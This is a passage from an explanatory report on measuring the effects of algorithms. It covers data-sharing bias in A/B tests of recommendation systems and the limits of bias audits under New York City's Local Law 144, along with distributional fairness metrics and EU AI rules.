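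Recommendation systems have a less obvious version of this problem, because both algorithms usually learn from the same data. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports evidence of it from an experiment that assigned whole countries to one of two algorithms. The new algorithm promoted recently published content. In countries that kept the old algorithm, people also engaged more with this content if they tended to watch the same things as people in the treated countries. The old algorithm had apparently learned from the new algorithm's users. When the control group's distribution shifts too, the difference between the two groups' distributions no longer measures the effect of switching everyone to the new algorithm.

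Shared data can even make the worse algorithm look better. Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, studied bandit algorithms, which repeatedly choose among options and learn from the results which ones work best. A greedy algorithm always picks whatever has done best so far. On its own, it can keep choosing a poor option indefinitely, so its total loss grows in proportion to time. If it shares data with an algorithm that explores by sometimes trying other options, it learns from those trials without incurring their losses, and its own total loss stays below a fixed limit. The experiment then favours the greedy algorithm, although a company that gave it to everyone would lose the exploration that made it look good. If the worse algorithm is worse because it explores too much, the experiment still favours the better one.

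Li and colleagues suggest checking overall performance during the staged launches that companies already use. If it gets worse as more users receive the apparently better algorithm, the algorithms were probably ranked in the wrong order.

Several designs reduce interference, each with a cost.

| Design | How it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster randomisation | Whole groups of similar users, or whole countries, get the same algorithm | Influence between clusters remains |
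| Data diversion | Each algorithm learns only from its own users | Both learn from less data, and the smaller group's algorithm may suffer more |
| User and item diversion | Each group of users also has its own set of items | Each algorithm has fewer items to recommend |
| Switchback | Everyone gets one algorithm, then the other, in alternating periods | Effects carry over between periods, and demand changes with the season |
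| Weighted training | Each algorithm gives less weight to data it would rarely have collected itself | The company has to estimate how likely each algorithm was to make each recommendation |

In simulations, Brennan and colleagues found that the first three designs each reduced the bias somewhat. Data diversion works better if the two groups are equal in size and the remaining users stay outside the comparison. Cluster randomisation also changes the sample calculations, because the bands above assume that people's outcomes are independent. An experiment on 40 countries may include millions of people, but for some purposes it has only 40 observations. Switchbacks are a poor choice for studying polarisation because it may take far longer to develop than any one period lasts.

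### A trial in the old algorithm's world

Even a trial in which the groups don't share data takes place in a world that the old algorithm has shaped. Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, define the resulting error as

$$\text{Bias}(\rho) = \tau_{\text{exp}}(\rho) - \tau^*$$

where $\tau_{\text{exp}}(\rho)$ is the effect measured when a share ρ of users get the new algorithm, and τ* is the effect of giving it to everyone and letting the system adjust. With a small ρ, video makers and game designers have little reason to change what they produce, and new content reaches too few people to become popular. Zheng and Zhao therefore expect trials to favour the old algorithm.

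Zheng and Zhao's evidence comes from the gaming platform Roblox. A new format for thumbnails, the small pictures that represent each game, had no significant effect in tests before either of its two launches, but analyses after the launches showed improvements. One possible reason is that creators had redrawn their pictures to suit the format. Changes to the ranking algorithm also did better after launch than before. Zheng and Zhao don't report the size of these effects, and a comparison after launch can pick up other changes on the platform. The cases therefore illustrate the bias but don't show how large it is.

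For a scoring rule, the bias could run in the opposite direction and hide harm. People need to know the rule and have time to respond to it strategically. If a lender tries a new cut-off on 1% of applicants, hardly anyone will learn of it or adjust their data, and the trial will show no bunching. In Colombia, scores began to pile up below the threshold only after officials had received the formula. A small trial can measure a rule's effect on the current population, but not the population the rule will eventually create. The distribution map in performative prediction describes that later population.

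Zheng and Zhao recommend raising the new algorithm's share in steps, including a stage at 50%, and checking whether the measured effect grows. They also suggest tracking how exposure spreads across popular and obscure items. Another option is to keep a small random group on the old algorithm after the launch. This preserves a control group but reverses the bias, because the old algorithm now runs under conditions shaped by the new one.

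### People who leave and launches without a control group

Random assignment protects a comparison only if the analyst keeps everyone in it. In the example where a group left a system that served it badly, average error fell to zero because the average excluded the people who had left. Netflix's delay measure has a similar gap, since a video that never starts has no delay to record. Lindon and colleagues therefore also monitor how often videos start successfully. In another test, this monitoring revealed a bug that stopped playback on some devices after about 11 seconds, which the delay measure alone could have missed.

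If people's outcomes are missing, the analyst can still calculate the range in which the effect could lie. Suppose 10% of people leave under the new algorithm and 4% under the old, and 5% of those who stay score below 25 in both groups. If everyone who left under the new algorithm would have scored below 25, and no one who left under the old one would have, the shares below 25 would be 14.5% and 4.8%. In the opposite case they would be 4.5% and 8.8%. The DTE at 25 could therefore be anywhere from −4.3 to +9.7 percentage points. Reweighting can narrow this range if recorded characteristics explain who left, but, as Kallus notes, it doesn't help if people left for reasons the data don't cover.

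Companies and governments often launch an algorithm for everyone at once, which leaves no control group. If they launch it in stages and choose the order of regions at random, the regions still waiting serve as a temporary control group. Otherwise, analysts can compare people who did and didn't come under the algorithm, but they have to assume that recorded characteristics account for every relevant difference between them, which nobody can fully check. In Colombia, Camacho and Conover had no randomised control group, but they could compare the official scores with separate household surveys. Such evidence is persuasive when the change is sharp and occurs at a score the rule uses as a cutoff. It would be much weaker if incomes spread out gradually.

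### Many outcomes at once

An algorithm may change income, debt and savings together, but tracking their joint distribution quickly becomes impractical as the number of attributes grows. If an analyst divides each of ten attributes into low, medium and high, there are 59,049 combinations, and a population of a million would average only 17 people per combination. Halving the typical error of an estimated Wasserstein distance can take about a thousand times as many people with ten attributes, compared with four times as many with one. There is also no natural way to rank people on ten attributes, so quantiles no longer have a simple meaning.

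*ML-assisted Randomization Tests for Detecting Treatment Effects in A/B Experiments* (Guo, Lee and Toulis, 2025) offers a partial solution for experiments with one outcome and many background characteristics. The method trains two machine-learning models to predict the outcome, one that is given the version each person received and one that isn't, and measures how much better the first predicts. It then randomly reassigns the version labels in the data many times, repeating the calculation each time. If the real improvement is larger than nearly all the simulated ones, the algorithm had some effect. The false alarm rate is correct for any sample size and any choice of model, and the test can detect effects that cancel out in the average.

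The test can't detect every change in shape. The models predict each person's expected outcome, so the test works when background data help to predict who gains and who loses. If the new algorithm raised outcomes for half of people and lowered them by the same amount for the other half, and nothing in the data distinguished the two groups, knowing which version of the algorithm each person had wouldn't improve the predictions.

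To compare several outcomes at once, an analyst can train a model to predict, from all of a person's outcomes, which version of the algorithm they received. If the model predicts better on new people than it does after the version labels have been shuffled, the joint distributions differ. The analyst still has to find out how they differ, and a change affecting only 1% of people will hardly improve the predictions.

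## Do fairness audits look at the whole distribution?

Most fairness audits don't look at the whole distribution. They usually divide people by sex or race and compare one number per group, such as the share who pass. This can miss differences in the shape of the groups' distributions, and it can't detect a split that occurs equally within every group.

### New York's two ratios

New York City's Local Law 144 is a useful case because its rules specify the calculations. Employers in the city may use an automated tool to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and they publish a summary of the results. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes the law as the world's first to mandate published bias audits of commercial algorithms, but prefers the term "disparate impact study" for the audits because they measure only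 one kind of bias and cover only race and gender.

If a tool selects people, the auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selects, then divides it by the highest share for any group to get the *impact ratio*. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, but under the *four-fifths rule*, a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination.

Many tools give scores instead, and the city changed its method for these. The first draft of the rules, from September 2022, used the ratio of the groups' mean scores, which depends on where the scale starts. Means of 30 and 50 give a ratio of 0.6, but if the vendor adds 100 points to every score, the ratio becomes 130/150, or 0.87. The second draft, from December 2022, compared the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's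 *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) kept this version, and the department's page on *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* gives July 5, 2023 as the start of enforcement.

### What the median misses

Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that neither version can reliably detect bias. They work for Holistic AI, a London firm that audits hiring tools and might gain from rules that call for more elaborate audits. But anyone can check the arithmetic of their best example, in which one group clusters around 50 and the other splits between 20 and 80. The table assumes two groups of equal size, with a standard deviation of 5 in the first and 10 in each half of the second.

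| Cut-off | Clustered group above it | Split group above it | Lower impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 97.7% | 51.1% | 0.52 |
| 50 (the median) | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 60 | 2.3% | 48.9% | 0.05 |

Both groups have a mean of 50, so they have perfect parity on both official metrics. But an employer with a cut-off of 60 would reject almost everyone in the clustered group, while an employer with a cut-off of 40 would reject almost half of the split group and hardly anyone in the clustered group.

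Comparing the shares of each group that score above the median can also flag the wrong group. Suppose group A has the scores of the normal city from the first section, and group B, which is equally large, has those of the city with the small low-scoring group. The overall median is 52.3, and 43% of group A and 57% of group B score above it. Group A's impact ratio is therefore 0.75, so an auditor would report a possible bias against group A, even though a tenth of group B scores far below everyone else.

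A cut-off of 25 wouldn't reveal the problem either. The second group's rejection rate would be almost four times as high, at 9.9% against 2.7%, but its impact ratio would be 0.93. If fewer than a fifth of a group fail, the ratio can't drop below 0.8, however badly those people do.

Filippi and colleagues also analysed real data on 77,460 candidates from a recruitment company. The company had trained ten models that scored people from 0 to 100, and it accepted those above 50. Checking each model for both gender and ethnicity gave 20 settings. In four of them, all involving ethnicity, using the median instead of the real cut-off changed the verdict for at least one group.

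| Model and group | Ratio at the median | Ratio at the real cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1, Black candidates | 0.80 (just above 0.8) | 0.79 |
| Model 2, Asian candidates | 0.80 (just below 0.8) | 0.91 |
| Model 3, two or more ethnicities | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Model 5, two or more ethnicities | 0.88 | 0.78 |

The first disagreement is too small to mean much, and in the second the median indicated a problem that the real cut-off didn't. The last two are more serious, because an official audit would have missed a ratio clearly below 0.8. The ratio of mean scores, from the first draft, was at least 0.84 for every group in all four settings.

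### Two replacement metrics

Filippi and colleagues propose calculating the impact ratio at every possible cut-off. If r(p) is a group's ratio when the employer rejects a share p of all candidates, their two metrics are

$$\text{AucDI} = \int_0^1 r(p)\,\pi(p)\,dp \qquad\qquad \text{PfDI} = \int_0^1 \mathbf 1\{r(p)\ge 0.8\}\,\pi(p)\,dp$$

AucDI is the average ratio, and PfDI is the probability that the ratio is at least 0.8 at a randomly chosen cut-off. The weights π(p) express how likely each rejection rate is. Filippi and colleagues weight all rates equally and suggest 0.8 as a provisional pass mark for both metrics.

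If the clusters in their example don't overlap, AucDI is 0.63 for the clustered group and 0.86 for the split group, while PfDI is 0.55 and 0.66. So AucDI flags only the clustered group. PfDI flags both because each group is at a disadvantage over a different range of cut-offs.

The new metrics gave mixed results on the company's data. In the three settings where only the real cut-off revealed a ratio below 0.8, PfDI flagged the affected group each time, but AucDI missed both groups of people with two or more ethnicities. PfDI also gave Asian candidates a score of only 0.50 under model 2, although their ratio at the real cut-off was 0.91. Averages over all cut-offs include many that the employer will never use.

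Filippi and colleagues concede that if the cut-off is known, testing it directly is better. The city's final rule already requires something close to this when the tool itself selects candidates. The median matters mainly when a vendor supplies scores and each employer sets its own cut-off.

### Pooled data and missing people

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. Holistic AI, the employer of Filippi and colleagues, produced a fifth of the reports. Gerchick and colleagues call the median cut-off unrealistic because employers set their own thresholds, and they recommend measuring disparities at all points in the score distribution.

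Gerchick and colleagues found even larger problems with the data. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and the rule excludes them from the calculation. Suppose a tool selects 50 of the 100 applicants known to belong to one group, and another 100 applicants have no recorded group. If all of the unrecorded applicants belonged to that group, its true selection rate could be anywhere from 25% to 75%. When the researchers applied this calculation to the published audits, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to come from a single group. If the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest, the figure would be 28%.

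The rule also lets auditors pool data from several employers. In the pymetrics hiring records discussed earlier, the pooled selection rates were 52.5% for Black applicants and 58.3% for White applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But when Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, as federal guidelines require, 10.6% of positions had a ratio for Black applicants that was below 0.8 and statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. About a quarter of applications from Black applicants went to these positions. Pooling hides such disparities because positions that favour a group offset those that disadvantage it, just as gains offset losses in a mean.

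A similar problem arises when an audit looks only at the end of a hiring process. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) examined Barcelona's public employment agency, where women made up 51.5% of registered jobseekers and 49.8% of those hired, with no significant disparity. It found five disparities at individual stages, including shortlisting impact ratios of 0.76 for full-time jobs and 0.79 for jobs with mid-range salaries.

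### Weak enforcement, now changing

New York's enforcement began slowly. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (June 2025), the head of the responsible department told the City Council that the department had received few complaints, was taking an "education-first approach", and was not an expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination.

In an audit published that December, the state comptroller called the department's enforcement ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. Three-quarters of the comptroller's test calls to the city's complaints line never reached the department. The department accepted most of the recommendations.

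The department's new commissioner, Sam Levine, took over in 2026 with more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that algorithmic decisions are among the department's main concerns and advises companies to list the employment tools they use. The New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) requires research into how these tools affect employees. Better enforcement would produce more audits and fewer errors, but the median would still be the required metric.

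In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) writes that the Trump administration is attacking the principle behind the federal four-fifths rule, that a screening method can be unlawful because of its unequal effects. Burrows, a former chair of the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, argues that the key legal question is whether a screen measures what the job requires. Comparing score distributions can't answer this, because a gap between groups may reflect a real requirement of the job or an irrelevant one.

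### Equal score distributions

A stricter standard requires the same distribution of scores in every group. If S is the score, then for any two groups A and B and every cut-off z,

$$P(S\ge z\mid A) = P(S\ge z\mid B)$$

All the impact ratios then equal 1, whatever cutoff an employer chooses. The Wasserstein distance between the groups' distributions measures how far a tool falls short. In the table above, the distance between the clustered and split groups is 26 points, although both official metrics are at parity.

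In 2020 Evgenii Chzhen and co-authors worked out how to equalise two distributions at the lowest cost in accuracy. Find a person's rank q within their own group, look up the score at that rank in each group, and average the two scores according to the groups' shares of the population:

$$\text{new score} = p_A F_A^{-1}(q) + p_B F_B^{-1}(q)$$

If the original scores were the best possible predictions, the adjustment raises the average squared error by $p_A p_B W_2^2$, where $W_2$ is the Wasserstein distance that averages squared gaps. In the example, $W_2$ is about 27 points and each group is half the population, so the increase is about 180. This corresponds to a typical change of 13 or 14 points in a person's score. Moving everyone only halfway to their new score halves the distance between the groups and adds a quarter as much squared error.

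The adjustment can also treat similar people very differently. Two members of the clustered group with scores of 49.4 and 50.6 are at the 45% and 55% quantiles of that group. The scores at those quantiles in the split group are about 33 and 67. The method averages the two groups' scores at each quantile, so the two people's new scores are about 41 and 59, and the gap between them grows from 1.2 points to about 18.

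It also gives different scores to people with identical records if they belong to different groups. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers from adjusting employment test scores by race or sex, so an American employer couldn't use this method in hiring. An auditor could still use the distance as a measurement.

Two other standards of equality conflict in a similar way. One requires equal error rates across groups, and the other requires a favourable decision to be equally reliable for every group. If groups differ in how often their members repay loans or obey a rule, an institution generally cannot meet both. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (Penn and Patty, 2026) shows that it sometimes can by changing the rewards or penalties attached to its decisions, because people behave differently when a decision matters more to them. But the institution may then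 have to give one group larger rewards or penalties than another for the same decision.

Even perfect parity doesn't rule out polarisation. If a rule sends half of men and half of women to 20 and everyone else to 80, the two groups' distributions are identical, and the Wasserstein distance between them is zero.

### The worst-served share

A tail-based measure, known in finance as *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), averages the losses of the worst-served fraction α of people. In 2019, Robert Williamson and Aditya Menon proposed a fairness version that applies it to groups' average errors. CVaR needs no group labels when applied to individuals, and the robust training described earlier minimises a closely related quantity.

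Suppose one speech recogniser gets 4% of words wrong for 95% of its users and 40% wrong for the rest, while another gets 7% wrong for everyone. The first has the lower average error, at 5.8% against 7%, but is far less accurate for the worst-served 5%. A company that chooses the second accepts slightly worse service for 95% of its users to make the recogniser usable for the other 5%.

The figure depends on the choice of α. At 5%, the first recogniser's figure is 40%, but at 50% it is only 7.6%, close to the second one's 7%. A small α limits the measure to the worst-served users, but leaves few people to measure. With 1,000 users, the worst-served 1% is ten people, and their high error may be partly due to chance.

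When each person receives a single yes-or-no decision, CVaR provides no information beyond the average error rate. If a tool wrongly rejects 4% of people, the worst-served tenth contains all of them, so its error rate is 40% whoever they are. CVaR becomes informative when losses vary in size or when the auditor has several observations of each person, such as the words in a speech recording.

### Measures without group labels

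Online platforms often don't know their users' race, and guessing it can introduce errors and invade privacy. In 2022 Tomo Lazovich and co-authors at Twitter tested an alternative, using economists' measures of inequality to describe how attention was spread across users. These can measure the combined effect of all the algorithms that shape a feed, whereas most fairness metrics measure one model at a time. The researchers found that they could use them to identify which of Twitter's content suggestion algorithms contributed more to skewed outcomes.

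The choice of measure still matters. Suppose that under one algorithm, the top 1% of authors receive half of all views and everyone else shares the rest equally. Under another, half of the authors receive nothing and the other half share all the views equally. The Gini coefficients are 0.49 and 0.50, so an analyst who monitored only the Gini coefficient would see almost no difference. But the top 1% get 50% of views under the first algorithm and 2% under the second, while the share of authors with no views rises from zero to 50%. Publishing these two shares alongside the Gini coefficient would show both kinds of concentration.

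Unequal attention can be fair, because people may prefer some authors for good reasons. An inequality measure is therefore most useful for comparing algorithms on the same users and content. It can't show which authors are neglected, and its value is the same whether they all write in one language or have nothing in common.

Group comparisons and inequality measures can complement each other. In 2018 Till Speicher and co-authors applied a family of inequality indices to fairness. Each index divides exactly into inequality between groups and inequality within them, and they showed that reducing the first can increase the second. In the example of the clustered and split groups, the means are equal, so all the inequality is within groups and an auditor who calculated only the between-group part would miss it.

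### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act classes most automated hiring and credit-scoring tools as high-risk. Providers of these tools must examine the training data for possible biases, choose metrics and thresholds before testing, and report, where appropriate, how well a system performs for specific people or groups. If a system keeps learning after its release, its provider must reduce the risk that biased outputs will distort its future inputs, the kind of feedback described in earlier sections.

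These duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The Digital Services Act has applied in full since February 2024. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess, at least once a year, the risks that they and their recommendation systems pose to fundamental rights, public debate and people's wellbeing. They must also pay for an annual independent audit. They must report indicators of the accuracy of their automated content moderation for each official EU language, which could reveal that speakers of one language get worse service.

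Neither the AI Act nor the Digital Services Act requires evidence about a whole distribution. Under the AI Act, a provider could report average accuracy for each group without saying how errors are spread within each group. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to consider how severe and probable a risk is, which gives them a reason to look at the worst-affected users, but it doesn't prescribe a statistic. Since October 2025, approved researchers have been able to request platforms' internal data to study these risks, so they may be able to calculate the distributions themselves.

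### The case for simple metrics

Auditors make mistakes even in impact ratios, which any reader of an audit can check with a single division. Gerchick and colleagues found that 54% of the audits contained at least one ratio above 1, which should be impossible when each group's selection rate is divided by the highest group's rate. In some audits, the published selection rate didn't match the published numbers of applicants and selections. Mistakes in an integral over hundreds of cut-offs would be harder to find.

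A fixed metric also gives the auditor less freedom to choose a convenient result, whereas AucDI depends on how different rejection rates are weighted. In the example with the clustered and split groups, the clustered group's AucDI would rise from 0.63 to a perfect 1 if an auditor gave weight only to rejection rates below one half. But a fixed ratio doesn't prevent manipulation of its data. The rule allows artificial test data when there are too few real applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found audits that drew the scores from a random-number generator, which would make almost any tool look fair.

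Simple metrics also work with smaller samples. If half of one group and 40% of another pass, an auditor needs about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. If an employer takes only the top 5% of one group and the top 4% of the other, the impact ratio is the same, but the auditor needs about 6,700 people per group. The Wasserstein distance also needs large samples, because of the chance differences described earlier.

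But even a simple ratio can be unreliable in very small groups. In the city's worked example of a selection tool, 7 of 17 Native American women pass, which gives a ratio of 0.79. One more pass would raise it to 0.90. The rule lets auditors omit the impact ratio for any category with less than 2% of the data, but a percentage is a poor guide to sample size. In an audit of 100,000 people, auditors could omit a category of almost 2,000, which is plenty for a reliable estimate. In the city's example of a scoring tool, with 168 candidates, the rule doesn't allow them to omit groups of four.

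A regulator could keep most of these advantages and cover more of the distribution by requiring impact ratios at the employer's real cut-off and at a few fixed ones, such as the scores that admit the top 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% of applicants. Auditors would report each job separately where there are enough people, and give the number of people used to calculate each ratio. In the example of the clustered and split groups, the clustered group's ratio would be about 0.05 or lower when the employer takes the top quarter. To detect a small group far behind, the audit would also need to compare rejection rates at the lowest cut-off, because the ratio of acceptance rates can stay above 0.8 even when one group's rejection rate is several times another's.
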